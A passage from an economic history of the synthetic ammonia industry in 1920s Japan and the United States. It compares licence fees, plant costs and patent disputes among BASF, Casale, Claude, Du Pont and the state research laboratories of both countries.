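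In 1920 Kuhlmann was the company most interested in BASF's process, but in these years it used Casale's in its own plants instead. By about 1930 it had also chosen an American design.

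## Japan: how the price of a licence fell

Japanese companies that approached BASF in 1919 had much less leverage than the French government, which could use the Armistice to bargain when it bought BASF's know-how for 5 million francs. BASF asked them for a licence fee of ¥5 million, more than four times the French price at the exchange rates of the time, and the companies refused to pay. In 1931 a Japanese company that had paid no licence fee was making 120 tons of ammonia a day by a very similar process.

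Japan needed ammonia mainly for ammonium sulphate. Chilean nitrate was unsuitable for flooded rice fields, where it broke down into poisonous nitrites, and the soybean cake that farmers used instead came largely from Manchuria. Khosla (2004), in *Entry Barriers and the Structure of the Japanese Ammonium Sulphate Industry*, estimates that imports, mostly British, met over 87 per cent of Japan's demand for sulphate before the war. Imports fell from 112,000 tons in 1913 to 2,000 in 1918, and prices soared. This mainly benefited two domestic producers, Nichitsu and later Denka, which made cyanamide and converted it into sulphate. Farmers disliked cyanamide itself because it was dirty and dusty, and they thought it would poison their crops. Both companies had high costs, and cheap sulphate made with synthetic ammonia was likely to arrive from Europe after the war.

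### A patent for ¥9,500 and know-how for ¥5 million

Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo, the largest of the family-owned conglomerates known as zaibatsu, had been interested in ammonia since the war. They first looked at a process the General Chemical Company was developing in the United States. Sumitomo took an option on it in 1918 and sent people to inspect it. According to Makino, in *Historical Development of Fertilizer Production Technologies*, Sumitomo found the technology difficult and the investment large, and asked the other two to join. They eventually dropped the plan.

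As Khosla writes, the American wartime work failed, but Travis shows that the company's chemists had solved several of the problems by 1919. A plant at Syracuse, New York, started up on 8 August 1921 with a capacity of 9 tons a day, and a much larger one followed in 1928. Khosla mistakenly writes that American production stopped right after the war and that the process was never fully developed, but this hardly affects his account of Japan, because the American owner did not license the process.

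The zaibatsu then turned to BASF. They easily obtained the right to use its patent, which Japan had granted in 1910. Makino recounts that in 1919 the government gave several Japanese parties exclusive use of it. In 1920, when the patent became part of Germany's reparations, they formed the Eastern Nitrogen Association and bought it from Tokyo prefecture for ¥9,500. BASF's fee for a working process was more than 500 times that amount. The ¥9,500 was hardly a market price, since the state was selling confiscated property to people who already had the right to use it. Even so, the buyers did not think owning the patent enabled them to build a plant.

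Khosla gives BASF's terms for a factory making 100,000 tons of sulphate a year, which would need about 26,000 tons of ammonia. Construction and equipment would cost about ¥50 million. On top of the ¥5 million fee, BASF wanted ¥25 for each ton of ammonia. If the factory ran at full capacity for ten years, each ton of sulphate would have to bear these charges:

| | Yen per ton of sulphate |
|---|---|
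| Construction and equipment | 50 |
| Licence fee | 5 |
| Royalty (¥25 ÷ 3.88) | 6 |
| Total | 61 |

The wholesale price of sulphate fell from ¥361 a ton in 1919 to ¥186 in 1921. At the lower price, these charges of ¥61 a ton would have taken a third of the revenue before the company paid for coke, sulphuric acid, wages or interest. Only ¥11 of the charges would have gone to BASF, so the factory would have been a daunting investment even with a free licence.

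Makino gives different figures, putting the investment at ¥35 million and BASF's demand, for the licence and other items, at ¥68 million. Khosla's figures for construction, the fee and twenty years of royalties also add up to ¥68 million, so Makino's ¥68 million may be the total cost rather than the price of the licence. Both agree that the terms were too much for the group.

The size of the plant was also a difficulty, because one factory would have supplied most of the roughly 120,000 tons of sulphate Japan was using each year. The association reorganised itself as a company with eight members in 1926 and had the patent extended by ten years. In 1932 it gave the patent back to the government and dissolved without having built anything.

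One of the patent's holders, Watanabe Katsusaburo, tried to work without BASF. He paid for a laboratory in Tokyo, where a chemist named Ishizaka built a plant around a gun barrel from a steelworks, with a capacity of 50 kilograms of ammonia a day. The money ran out after a bank failed, and in 1924 the staff and equipment passed to Dai-Nihon Jinzo Hiryo, Japan's largest maker of phosphate fertilizer.

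### Noguchi buys an experiment

Noguchi Shitagau (also read Jun), the founder of Nichitsu, was an electrical engineer who had gone into chemicals to find a use for surplus hydropower. In 1921 he travelled to Europe to revise his cyanamide licence and visited Luigi Casale's experimental plant in Italy. According to Makino, he decided to buy the process the moment he smelled the ammonia. He had competition. Rouwenhorst and colleagues count three Japanese delegations to Casale's plant that year.

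Noguchi paid ¥1 million for a licence to Casale's process, a fifth of BASF's fee. The risk was considerable, since even Casale's plant at Terni was still experimental. But Noguchi had bought a risky process before, when he licensed the cyanamide process in 1908. He also had his own power stations, so he could make hydrogen by electrolysis.

Nichitsu began building at Nobeoka, on the southern island of Kyushu, in 1922 and made its first ammonia on 5 October 1923, with Casale there to supervise. Nearly all the main equipment was foreign. The converter and compressors were imported, the electrolytic cells were the Giacomo Fauser type, and the air-separation plant was the Georges Claude type. Noguchi had hoped to use Japanese machinery, but Japanese firms could not yet make it.

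Makino gives the initial capacity as 5 tons of ammonia a day, whereas Rouwenhorst and colleagues give 7,000 tons a year. The larger figure probably includes two additional converters. According to Travis, the directors of the American Casale company heard when the Japanese plant was two months old that Nichitsu had ordered two more converters of 7.5 tons a day each. These would bring Nobeoka's capacity to 20 tons a day, or 7,000 tons in a working year of 350 days.

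Synthetic ammonia more than halved Nichitsu's cost of making sulphate. The company used the same process for its next plants:

| Plant | Date | Ammonia capacity or output |
|---|---|---|
| Nobeoka | late 1923 | 7,000 tons a year |
| Nobeoka, enlarged | 1927 | 19,500 tons a year |
| Minamata | 1926 | 21,500 to 32,000 tons a year, later 100 tons a day |
| Hungnam, Korea | 1930 | 120 tons a day |
| Hungnam and a second plant nearby | 1938 | 480 tons a day |

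The two Korean plants together had almost three-quarters of the capacity that Oppau and Leuna had reached by 1918. They ran on hydropower in a country that Japan had annexed in 1910. Rouwenhorst and colleagues describe state-sponsored chemical programmes as a key part of Japan's colonial policy, and Molony, in *Technology and Investment*, traces Noguchi's growing ties with civilian and military leaders. Nichitsu's growth in Korea is therefore weaker evidence of the commercial merits of Casale's process than Nobeoka, where Noguchi had risked his company's money in an open market.

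### Suzuki pays more and gets less

The Suzuki trading house, another fast-growing conglomerate, bought Claude's process at about the same time. It agreed to pay ¥5 million, as much as BASF had asked, for half the planned capacity. The royalty of ¥40 a ton was also higher than BASF's. But Claude's small units were attractive in a small market because Suzuki could start with one and add more. Construction and equipment were also expected to cost less, at ¥200 per ton of yearly sulphate capacity against BASF's ¥500.

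Work began at Hikoshima, at the western tip of Japan's main island, in July 1923. Four instructors came from Air Liquide, and the first unit was running by December 1924. Most of the trouble that Makino describes came from making the hydrogen, rather than from Claude's 1,000-atmosphere converters, the most unusual part of the plant. Suzuki made hydrogen from coal, and the gas generator kept breaking down. The stages that removed hydrogen sulphide, carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide also caused problems. Noguchi had avoided these problems by making hydrogen by electrolysis.

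Suzuki never built more than about 6,000 of the planned 50,000 tons of sulphate capacity. The trading house collapsed in the financial crisis of 1927, and in 1929 Mitsui's mining company took over the licence and the plant for ¥1.5 million. Mitsui also got the royalty cut to a third, about ¥13 a ton. If that means a ton of ammonia, the royalty was a little over ¥3 per ton of sulphate. Fauser's royalty of 2.5 per cent of the selling price was almost exactly the same at 1929 prices, which suggests that Claude's side had to match its competitors. Mitsui struggled for some time to get the process working. It brought a new plant into production in 1931–32, with hydrogen from coke ovens.

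### The government's own process

The Japanese government founded a Provisional Nitrogen Research Laboratory in Tokyo in May 1918. It wanted Japan to be able to compete in chemicals after the war, and it planned to use German patents under a wartime law. No private company took part, because industry had little experience with high-pressure machinery and the work had military uses, according to Kobayashi and Kameyama's history of two state laboratories, *明治・大正時代のイノベーション* (2021). The army provided an engineer, and professors from two universities advised.

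The chemists began with Haber's papers and the patents, from which they learned that the best catalyst was iron oxide with small amounts of alumina and potassium oxide. In about 1924, after five years of experiments, a bench converter was making 2 kilograms of ammonia a day. For the pilot plant, the laboratory bought an air-separation unit from Linde in Germany and electrolytic cells from the United States. The Japan Steel Works made the converter, a nickel-chromium steel tube three metres long.

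In 1925 a group led by Shibata Katsutaro found a cheap way to make the catalyst. They melted mill scale, the oxide crust that forms on hot iron and that steelworks treated almost as waste, with 4 to 5 per cent alumina and up to 4 per cent potassium oxide. They then crushed the product and sieved out pieces 5 to 8 millimetres across. The catalyst's composition was close to BASF's, although Kobayashi and Kameyama present the work as the project's great original achievement. The originality lay mainly in the raw material and the preparation, which the patents had not described.

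The pilot plant made 30 kilograms of ammonia an hour, or about 700 a day, at 200 atmospheres and 500 °C. It probably could not sustain this on its own hydrogen. That rate needs nearly 60 cubic metres of hydrogen an hour, and the American cells supplied 11. The laboratory may have run the converter on stored gas or had another source.

By 1925 politicians were getting impatient, and one member of parliament asked whether the money would be better spent subsidising companies that already made fertilizer with foreign processes. The government's representative replied that a better method was nearly ready. Companies were not convinced. Dai-Nihon Jinzo bought Fauser's process in 1926, although it had Ishizaka's team, and Sumitomo later bought one from the Nitrogen Engineering Corporation (NEC), an American plant contractor.

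The laboratory finally found a user in Mori Nobuteru, who founded Showa Fertilizer in 1928. Mori had first tried to buy a foreign process. Khosla calls one candidate the German "Woody" process, almost certainly a misreading of Uhde, a German engineering firm. Makino writes that Showa considered two processes, Uhde's and Fauser's, and Uhde is spelled "Ūde" in Japanese script. Khosla's table also gives Mont-Cenis as another name for "Woody", and Kobayashi and Kameyama list a German Mont-Cenis–Uhde process, which worked at only about 100 atmospheres.

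In 1929 the laboratory let Showa use its results and six patents free of charge, and two of its leading engineers joined the company. Someone at a rival firm offered to forfeit his head if a Japanese process ever made ammonia. Showa started building at Kawasaki, near Tokyo, in July 1930 and produced ammonia on 3 April 1931. With six units of 20 tons a day each, the plant was the largest ammonia plant in Japan proper and could make enough for 150,000 tons of sulphate a year. Japanese manufacturers supplied 95 per cent of the equipment, including compressors from Kobe Steel and electrolytic cells from Hitachi, and only the air-separation plant was foreign.

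The licence was not strictly free of charge, because Khosla says it carried a very low royalty, though no licence fee. Kobayashi and Kameyama report that the laboratory had received ¥580,000 in patent fees by 1943. If Showa paid all of it and ran at its original full capacity, the royalty was about a third of a yen per ton of sulphate, compared with the more than ¥6 that BASF had wanted. Taxpayers had already paid for the ten years of research behind the process.

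### What each licence cost

The fees are easiest to compare per ton of yearly capacity. BASF's, for example, was ¥5 million for 100,000 tons of sulphate, or ¥50 a ton. Khosla's figures, which he took mostly from company histories, give:

| Process | Company | Fee (million yen) | Capacity (tons of sulphate a year) | Fee per ton (yen) | Construction and equipment per ton (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
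| Haber-Bosch | Consortium, 1919–20 (declined) | 5 | 100,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Casale | Nichitsu, 1921 | 1 | 60,000 | 17 | – |
| Claude | Suzuki, early 1920s | 5 | 50,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Uhde | Showa, late 1920s (declined) | 1.5 | 100,000 | 15 | 80 (equipment only) |
| Fauser | Showa, late 1920s (declined) | 0.8 | 100,000 | 8 | 20–30 (equipment only) |
| NEC | Sumitomo, started 1931 | 0.45 | 40,000 | 11 | 195 |
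| State laboratory | Showa, started 1931 | 0 | 150,000 | 0 | 112 |

Licence fees rose before they fell. Noguchi got a bargain in 1921, and Suzuki then paid six times as much per ton for a process that worked less well. By the late 1920s, every seller was asking ¥15 or less. Khosla attributes the fall to competition, since buyers could now choose among several processes that had worked commercially.

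Part of the fall in the licence fee followed the fall in fertilizer prices. BASF's ¥50 fee was 27 per cent of the price of a ton of sulphate in 1921, and NEC's ¥11 fee was 9 per cent in 1929. As a share of the sulphate price, the fee fell by two-thirds, compared with nearly four-fifths in yen. At the inflated prices of 1919, BASF's fee was only 14 per cent of the sulphate price.

Buyers saved far more on the plant than on the licence fee. Between BASF's offer and Sumitomo's plant, the cost of construction and equipment fell by ¥305 per ton of capacity, while the fee fell by ¥39. Some of this drop reflects a general fall in prices, and the plants made hydrogen in different ways. Even so, by 1930 a company that had been unable to get a BASF licence in 1920 was better off without one.

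### Was the market too small?

Until the late 1920s, Nichitsu and Denka made about three-quarters of Japan's sulphate. Historians had usually attributed the lack of new competitors to cheap imports and a small market. Khosla argues that access to affordable technology mattered more.

He tests the market explanation by estimating how far a new plant would have pushed down the price. From data for 1912 to 1939 he finds that a price cut of 1 per cent raised demand for sulphate by about 1.5 per cent. Turned round, this gives a rough rule:

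percentage fall in price ≈ (extra output ÷ total consumption) × 100 ÷ 1.5

Consumption averaged 185,000 tons a year in 1919–23. An extra 60,000 tons was 32 per cent of that, so the price would have had to fall by about 21 per cent for farmers to buy it all. Khosla's own estimates use the figures for individual years:

| Year | Fall in price for 60,000 extra tons | Fall in price for 100,000 extra tons |
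|---|---|---|
| 1921 | ¥34–36 (20%) | ¥56–60 (30%) |
| 1923 | ¥28–30 (15%) | ¥46–50 (25%) |
| 1929 | under ¥10 (8%) | ¥15 (12%) |

On these numbers, the plant BASF proposed would have been very risky in 1921, while one the size of the Nobeoka plant might have been profitable. By 1929 the market could have absorbed the output of either.

These estimates probably exaggerate the danger, because they treat all the new output as an addition to supply. Japan imported an average of 181,000 tons a year between 1922 and 1926, so a new factory that could match the import price might have replaced foreign sulphate and left total supply unchanged. Although foreign producers could have responded by cutting their prices, and Nichitsu, which used only 50 to 70 per cent of its capacity until 1926–27, could have increased its output, Japan imported enough to leave room for another producer.

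Profits also suggest that imports had not made the market hopeless. Fertilizer companies earned an average of 13.6 per cent on their paid-up capital in the 1920s, against 12.9 per cent for manufacturing as a whole. Denka should have been among the first to suffer from imports, because it stayed with the expensive cyanamide process and bought most of its electricity, yet its share of domestic output rose from 20 per cent in 1923 to 29 per cent in 1925.

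Khosla is less convincing when he calls the consortium too cautious about demand. He says it expected the market to grow by about 80,000 tons a year, but average consumption rose from 185,000 tons in 1919–23 to 360,000 in 1924–28, an increase of about 35,000 tons a year. If Khosla has reported the forecast correctly, the consortium was too optimistic. His criticism makes sense only if 80,000 tons was the total increase it expected over several years.

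An obvious objection to Khosla's main conclusion is that Noguchi found a process in 1921 and paid just ¥1 million for it. The zaibatsu could have done the same, and Khosla accepts that they were unwilling to gamble on an untested method. Newcomers took the risk instead, and *New Konzerns* places both Noguchi's group and Mori's among five business groups that rose in the 1930s outside the old zaibatsu.

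But Noguchi's purchase may also have made it harder for other Japanese companies to follow him. Casale's licences were usually exclusive, Suzuki had Claude's process, and neither General Chemical's nor Fauser's was then for sale abroad. A third Japanese company that wanted to make ammonia in 1924 may therefore have been able to buy a process only from BASF. Dai-Nihon Jinzo bought Fauser's process in 1926, the year it became available abroad, and began production in 1928. The market had been growing for years without attracting a successful newcomer, so this timing is good evidence for Khosla's view.

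The evidence is weaker for the companies that followed. By the time Showa and Sumitomo started up in 1931, technology was cheaper and the market was about three times as large as in the early 1920s, so it is hard to tell how much each change encouraged companies to enter. Khosla doubts that so many would have done so if the market had not grown. The new producers started during a world glut, with sulphate below ¥100 a ton, and soon relied on a domestic cartel and agreements with foreign producers to hold up the price.

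I.G. Farben, BASF's successor, began to license the Haber-Bosch process actively in Japan only in the 1930s. The first plant to use it, at Kurosaki in Kyushu, opened in 1937. Makino thinks the Germans had held on to their export business for too long and let other processes into Japan. Exporting had been reasonable for a while, since Japan's imports of sulphate from all countries rose to an average of 293,000 tons a year in 1927–32. But by 1934 Japan was making about 200,000 tons of ammonia a year, more than any country except Germany and the United States.

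## The United States: public research, seized patents and a purchased process

By 1920 American officers had inspected Oppau, and the US government had seized BASF's American patents. Yet in 1927 all US plants together made about 80 tons of synthetic ammonia a day, less than the single works Nichitsu opened in Korea three years later. (American tons are short tons of 2,000 pounds, about a tenth less than a tonne.) Part of the delay was technical, as the failure of the government's wartime plant shows. But several workable processes were available by 1924, and growth remained slow after that because the country already had plenty of nitrogen.

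### Why the Sheffield plant failed

In June 1916 Congress gave the president $20 million to investigate ways of making nitrates for munitions and fertilizer. A committee of scientists and engineers advised the War Department to take over the General Chemical Company's process and try it in a pilot plant. General Chemical had begun work on ammonia after BASF presented Haber's method at a congress in New York in 1912. According to Ernst, the company was preparing to build a unit of 7.5 tons a day at Shadyside, New York. The government decided instead to build a plant of 30 tons a day, equal to four such units, before anyone had run one.

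President Wilson chose Sheffield, Alabama, as the site for the plant on 28 September 1917, according to the University of North Alabama's *Nitrate Plant*, a collection of construction photographs. *Ammonia* (Cummings, Wood and colleagues, 2025) uses US government archives to describe the plant's construction and early operation. Workers finished it in ten months, about as fast as BASF had built Leuna. The plant made its first ammonia in September 1918 and its first ammonium nitrate the day after the Armistice. But only one 7.5-ton unit was ready by then, and it never ran continuously.

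Much of the trouble came from making the gas. BASF removed the oxygen from its air in a separate generator, but the engineers at Sheffield blew air straight into the vessel where steam turned carbon monoxide into hydrogen. The oxygen supplied useful heat but also burned some of the hydrogen, the most expensive ingredient, back to water. If the air provided all the nitrogen, about 15 per cent of the hydrogen was lost this way. The resulting gas contained 29 per cent carbon dioxide and 3 per cent carbon monoxide, and the plant had only one water wash to remove the carbon dioxide.

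BASF used two columns for the steam reaction and spread the catalyst over shallow grids. Sheffield had one column packed full, which made the catalyst less effective and more likely to break. Government chemists at an experimental station in Laurel Hill, New York, recommended a second column, but nobody built it.

General Chemical's ammonia catalyst needed much cleaner gas than this. It consisted of porous iron with metallic sodium, on a support of kaolin, a white clay. Impurities in the gas damaged it, and the sodium also reacted with the clay. Every step of its preparation was slow and hard to repeat exactly, so a plant could not easily keep replacing ruined catalyst.

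Cummings and colleagues blame many of these problems on a decision to avoid BASF's patents. They also write that General Chemical had bought the North American patent rights, which would have made the decision unnecessary. Travis mentions no such purchase and describes the company's chemists searching published articles and patent applications, so they were probably designing around BASF's patents. But this can explain only part of the failure, because the engineers also lacked know-how and the army's wartime needs left them no time to acquire it on a smaller unit.

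The government closed the plant in 1919. It had also built a cyanamide plant at nearby Muscle Shoals, the largest in the world, which ran for a two-month test. Jones (1920), in *Nitrogen, its fixation, its uses in peace and war*, put the cost of the government's wartime nitrogen plants at about $100 million and noted that they were idle.

### A country with plenty of nitrogen

American farmers did not need synthetic ammonia as badly as Japanese or Italian ones. They could buy Chilean nitrate, and cyanamide from a factory on the Canadian side of Niagara Falls. Above all, steel companies were replacing beehive coke ovens, which wasted the ammonia in the coal, with ovens that recovered it. Ernst reports that by-product nitrogen rose from 22,901 tons in 1910 to 86,960 in 1919. By 1925, according to Travis, these ovens could make well over 600,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year. That requires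 about 420 tons of ammonia a day, five times the output of all American synthetic plants in 1927. The coke makers would have produced the ammonia whatever it sold for, so a new synthetic producer could not expect them to cut back.

Most of the early plants therefore aimed to sell ammonia for refrigeration. Meat packers, brewers and cold stores used liquid ammonia as a coolant and paid well for it, but the market was small. In 1923 American producers made nearly 24 million pounds for this purpose, worth $6.4 million, or about 27 cents a pound. That was only 33 tons a day, which two of Oppau's converters could have supplied.

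Nitric acid was another possible outlet, and costs that Ernst reproduces show why it opened late. Making a ton of concentrated acid from ammonia cost $23.60 plus the price of 606 pounds of ammonia. Making it from Chilean nitrate cost $32.00 plus the price of 2,840 pounds of nitrate, which at the 1927 quotation of $2.25 per hundred pounds comes to $95.90. (Ernst gives $63.90, apparently because he left out the $32.) Ammonia was therefore the cheaper starting material only if its price, p, in dollars a pound, satisfied

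23.60 + 606p < 95.90

or in other words if it cost less than about 12 cents a pound. Ammonia for refrigeration still sold for 15 cents in 1924. Late in 1925 its price fell by half, and chemical companies began turning ammonia into nitric acid on a large scale. The same fall ruined some of the companies that made the ammonia.

### Syracuse and the catalyst from Oppau

General Chemical built on its work for Sheffield, and by 1919 it had found a suitable steel for the converter and improved its catalyst. Late that year it set up a joint company to make ammonia at Syracuse, New York, with the Solvay Process Company, a soda manufacturer that had a large works there.

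Solvay Process brought access to British research. It and Brunner Mond both used the soda process of the Belgian firm Solvay et Cie, which required its licensees to share technical information. Brunner Mond's analyses of the Oppau catalysts went to Syracuse under this arrangement, and copies are still in the Solvay Process archives.

In 1920 both American companies merged with five others to form Allied Chemical & Dye. Travis sees the merger partly as a defensive move. Du Pont, the explosives maker, had begun talks with BASF about a Haber-Bosch plant in the United States, and General Chemical and Solvay Process had been hoping for a similar arrangement. The talks failed, and Du Pont lost interest in ammonia for a time.

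The Syracuse plant started up on 8 August 1921, making hydrogen from coke as BASF did. A month later Allied's chairman, William Nichols, made a surprise announcement of the news at an American Chemical Society lunch. The plant was running more than two years before Billingham, although the findings from Oppau had come from Billingham's owner. It was much smaller, at 9 tons a day against the 100 planned for Billingham, and General Chemical's chemists had already made their mistakes on publicly funded work in Alabama.

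Refrigeration customers rejected the plant's ammonia as impure until the company installed distillation equipment. In 1922 a German observer, Bruno Waeser, suspected that the plant was having technical difficulties. Allied treated it largely as an experiment, using it to train operators and look for markets. Allied's head, Orlando Weber, then moved money out of dyes and into ammonia and other inorganic products, and planned a far larger works at Hopewell, Virginia.

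### The government laboratory and its 3-ton unit

In March 1919 the War Department opened the Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory in Washington. It had a staff of about 110, including 35 to 50 chemists, according to the Science History Institute's catalogue entry *Model of a synthetic ammonia plant*. Theodore Sill, one of the American officers who visited Oppau, called it a wonder of modern technology. The visitors brought home catalyst samples, which went to the laboratory for testing.

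Alfred Larson, one of its chemists, developed a catalyst much like BASF's. Travis has no doubt that Larson worked from the samples and from German patents. By the mid-1920s the recipe for such a catalyst, which General Chemical's chemists had lacked in 1917, was public. Ernst quotes an American patent that describes melting iron in a stream of oxygen, stirring in about 1 per cent each of potassium oxide and aluminium oxide, letting the mass cool and breaking it into pieces.

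Researchers also had to learn how fast to push gas through a converter. Ernst reports that at 300 atmospheres and 475 °C, a cubic foot of one catalyst could treat 10,000 cubic feet of gas an hour and produce a mixture with 25 per cent ammonia, or 2,500 cubic feet of ammonia. At ten times the flow, the gas had less time to approach equilibrium and contained only 10 per cent ammonia, but the hourly output rose fourfold to 10,000 cubic feet. But the pump then had to move ten volumes of gas for each volume of ammonia instead of four, and the heat of the reaction was spread over more gas, which made it harder to keep the catalyst hot.

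The laboratory combined its results in a complete unit that made 3 tons of ammonia a day at about 200 atmospheres. From 1924 it gave its results to any company that asked. Timothy Johnson, a historian writing for the History Project, found letters showing that its staff gave patents and samples to fertilizer makers for practically nothing. The first user was Pacific Nitrogen in Seattle, where the laboratory's staff supervised construction. Mathieson Alkali and Roessler & Hasslacher, two chemical companies at Niagara Falls, followed.

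Most of these companies had hydrogen left over from making other products. Roessler & Hasslacher, for example, got it from making sodium and used the ammonia to make cyanide. A 3-ton unit was a good way to use this hydrogen but far too small to make fertilizer at a competitive price. In 1927 the four plants that made ammonia by the laboratory's process produced a total of 17 tons a day.

Japan's state laboratory also provided its process for little or nothing, and Showa used it to build a plant producing 120 tons a day. The two laboratories had reached similar technical results, but Showa was entering a market that still imported much of its sulphate, while the American companies would have had to compete with ammonia from coke ovens. The Washington laboratory probably did more for the industry through its chemists than through its process. Larson and several others later worked for ammonia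 companies, and Du Pont modelled its own catalyst laboratory on the government's.

### Casale's factory at Niagara Falls

In the United States, Luigi Casale and his backers took the risk of running a plant themselves instead of selling the sole rights, as they did elsewhere. In 1923 they founded the Ammonia Corporation in New York to own the American patents, and the Niagara Ammonia Company to run a plant that would demonstrate the process to customers. Electric Bond & Share, a utilities group founded by General Electric, took about a fifth of Niagara Ammonia's shares, presumably because it hoped that ammonia makers would buy a lot of electricity.

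The company's president, Colonel Frederick Pope, was a chemical engineer who had toured German chemical works twice in 1919. He bought 116 electrolytic cells for $40,356 and the electrical equipment to run them for $45,308. Converters, compressors and pumps came by ship from Italy. Hooker, a chlorine manufacturer next door, owned the site and also sold the company by-product hydrogen from May 1924.

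In July 1924 Pope gave the board these figures for the first month's production:

| July 1924 | Dollars |
|---|---|
| 72,000 pounds of ammonia at 15 cents | 10,800 |
| Hydrogen | 5,000 |
| Wages | 4,000 |
| Supplies | 600 |
| Left over, before overheads and selling costs | 1,200 |

The plant was making little more than a ton of ammonia a day with a converter rated at about seven, so wages would have mattered less as output rose, but the hydrogen bill would have grown. When the price of ammonia halved late in 1925, the same 72,000 pounds would have brought in $5,400, barely enough to pay for the hydrogen. This comparison is too harsh if part of the July bill was a fixed charge, as it may have been. But Ernst confirms that the price cut forced the company to shut down its electrolytic cells, even though it had a fairly cheap power contract.

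Customers were also hard to win. A chemist from Armour, the Chicago meat packer, found three or four times as much water and foreign gas in Niagara's ammonia as was acceptable for refrigeration. A manager there warned that a bad first batch would give the product a "black eye", and Niagara had to buy a still for $10,000 to $15,000.

Pope resigned in November 1924. The plant never made more than 8 tons a day, and hardly anyone applied for a licence. By March 1926 Niagara Ammonia owed its parent company $625,000. Nichitsu had made money with Casale's converters at Nobeoka from 1923, so the process was not at fault. Nichitsu had its own hydropower and sold sulphate in a country where it was scarce, whereas Niagara Ammonia bought its power and hydrogen and depended on a market of 33 tons a day.

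### What the seized patents were worth

During the war the US government confiscated German-owned patents, and the Chemical Foundation took them over and licensed them to American companies. The confiscated patents included some on several nitrogen processes. In November 1923, before its plant was running, Niagara Ammonia's board considered taking a licence for one of them.

The directors approved the licence "only as a measure of defense", because no court had yet ruled on Casale's American patents and they worried that someone might sue. They did not want it for technical guidance, since they already had Casale's designs and were importing his machinery. The licence proved poor protection, because the company that did sue owned Claude's American patents rather than German ones.

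Two other companies, Armour and National Ammonia, took licences from the Foundation in 1926. National Ammonia was the largest distributor of ammonia for refrigeration in the eastern states. It had ties to the Seattle plant, which used the government laboratory's version of the German process, so it too may have wanted legal cover.

After the seizure, American companies could use the best German methods without fear of a suit from BASF. This protection was valuable because anyone who used promoted iron and a recycle loop at 200 atmospheres was following BASF closely, and avoiding those methods had proved costly at Sheffield. The patents also helped Larson, who had a well-staffed laboratory and catalyst from Oppau to compare them with.

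The seized patents did not enable a company to build a plant. The Japanese companies that bought BASF's patent had run into the same difficulty. Du Pont could have taken a licence from the Foundation like anyone else, but it negotiated with BASF instead, and when that failed it turned to Claude.

### How Du Pont got Casale's patents

Du Pont's interest revived early in 1923, when a representative of Air Liquide described Claude's process in exaggerated terms to Fin Sparre, the head of Du Pont's development department. Sparre thought the high yield might make Allied's process obsolete. A Du Pont party visited Montereau in October and was disappointed, and Claude himself told the visitors that the process was not fully developed. Du Pont bought the exclusive American rights in the summer of 1924, after Claude had improved the converters.

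DuPont also bought National Ammonia, which gave it customers before it had a plant. In May 1925 it formed a subsidiary, Lazote, with Air Liquide holding a quarter of the capital. Lazote's works at Belle, near Charleston, West Virginia, opened on 1 April 1926 and used coke for its hydrogen. Nearly everything gave trouble, including the compressors, the gas purification and the converters, and there were explosions and casualties. Lazote's new method of removing carbon monoxide from the gas did work well. It combined the carbon monoxide with hydrogen to make methanol, so a costly cleaning step also yielded a second product to sell.

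Casale's was then the only established process for large plants that an American company could license. Du Pont had already paid for compressors that worked at very high pressure, which suited the process. The company could have asked the Ammonia Corporation for a licence, but according to Travis, it set out to acquire the patents instead.

In June 1925 Claude received an American patent, which he assigned to Lazote, on cooling the converter's outer wall with the incoming gas. Lazote announced that it would enforce the patent, and in 1926 it sued the Ammonia Corporation and Niagara Ammonia in Buffalo, New York, for damages and an order to stop production. Travis says the case depended mainly on the very high pressure used in both Claude's and Casale's processes. The claim about the wall was at least as dangerous to the defendants, because the cool outer shell was the central feature of Casale's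 converter.

No account of the proceedings appears to have survived, and no court decided who was right. Casale had a respectable case. He had applied for an American patent on his converter in October 1920 and received it in 1922. A French government adviser had also judged his design new and Claude's patents worthless. But Casale died in February 1927, and his American companies were deep in debt.

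The two sides settled in private in the last week of May 1927. On 27 May the directors of both Casale companies resigned or were removed, and Du Pont's men took their places. Du Pont announced that it had acquired the patent rights, and took over the outside investors' shares. In July it closed the Niagara Falls plant. In January 1928 the new directors had both companies declare bankruptcy. Niagara Ammonia had debts of $947,748 and assets of $107,899. The Ammonia Corporation owed $821,714 to Lazote, which eventually acquired the patents. Du Pont shipped the Italian converters to Belle.

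A newspaper report of the bankruptcy valued the foreign patents, chiefly Casale's, at $350,000. The royalty on his process had been $5 a ton in 1925. By about 1930 Belle had capacity for 100 tons a day with Casale's process, which would have cost $175,000 a year at the 1925 royalty. Owning the patents would therefore have paid for itself in about two years, and it also let Du Pont decide whether any American competitor could use them.

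Travis presents the lawsuit as a deliberate plan to bring down a weaker rival. The speed of the takeover supports this reading, though he infers the motive from events, not from a Du Pont document stating it. The suit probably only hastened the end of Niagara Ammonia, which had been losing money since the price collapse and had no prospect of cheaper hydrogen.

### Eight plants in 1927

Ernst lists the American plants at about the time of the takeover. The table adds the processes from Travis. "Government" means the laboratory's process.

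| Company and place | Process | Hydrogen | Rated tons a day | Actual tons a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied, Syracuse, New York | General Chemical | Water gas, some by-product | 40 | 40 |
| Lazote, Belle, West Virginia | Claude | Water gas | 25 | 15 |
| Niagara Ammonia, Niagara Falls | Casale | By-product | 17 | 8 |
| Mathieson Alkali, Niagara Falls | Government | By-product | 10 | 10 |
| Roessler & Hasslacher, Niagara Falls | Government | By-product | 3 | 3 |
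| Pacific Nitrogen, Seattle | Government | Electrolysis | 3 | 3 |
| Great Western, Pittsburg, California | Government | By-product | 1 | 1 |
| Commercial Solvents, Peoria, Illinois | Government | By-product | 15 | 0 (switched to methanol) |
| Total | | | 114 | 80 |

Travis gives 30 tons of ammonia a day for the Syracuse plant, but his yearly total matches only the output that Ernst attributes to water gas. Ernst lists another 3,800 tons of nitrogen a year from by-product hydrogen, which brings the plant to 40 tons of ammonia a day.

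Only the Syracuse plant was making more than Oppau had made when it opened in 1913. Electrolysis, the basis of the industry in Italy and of much of it in Japan, accounted for less than 4 per cent of American production. Cheap coal and the by-product hydrogen at Niagara Falls explain most of the difference.

Although these plants were small, they had come to supply nearly all the ammonia used in refrigeration and the chemical industry. A company that wanted to expand much further had to sell fertilizer, which required a plant large enough to undercut nitrate and coke-oven ammonia on price. Allied was the first to build one, at Hopewell. It opened late in 1928 and was soon making ammonium sulphate and sodium nitrate, using hydrogen from the company's own coke.

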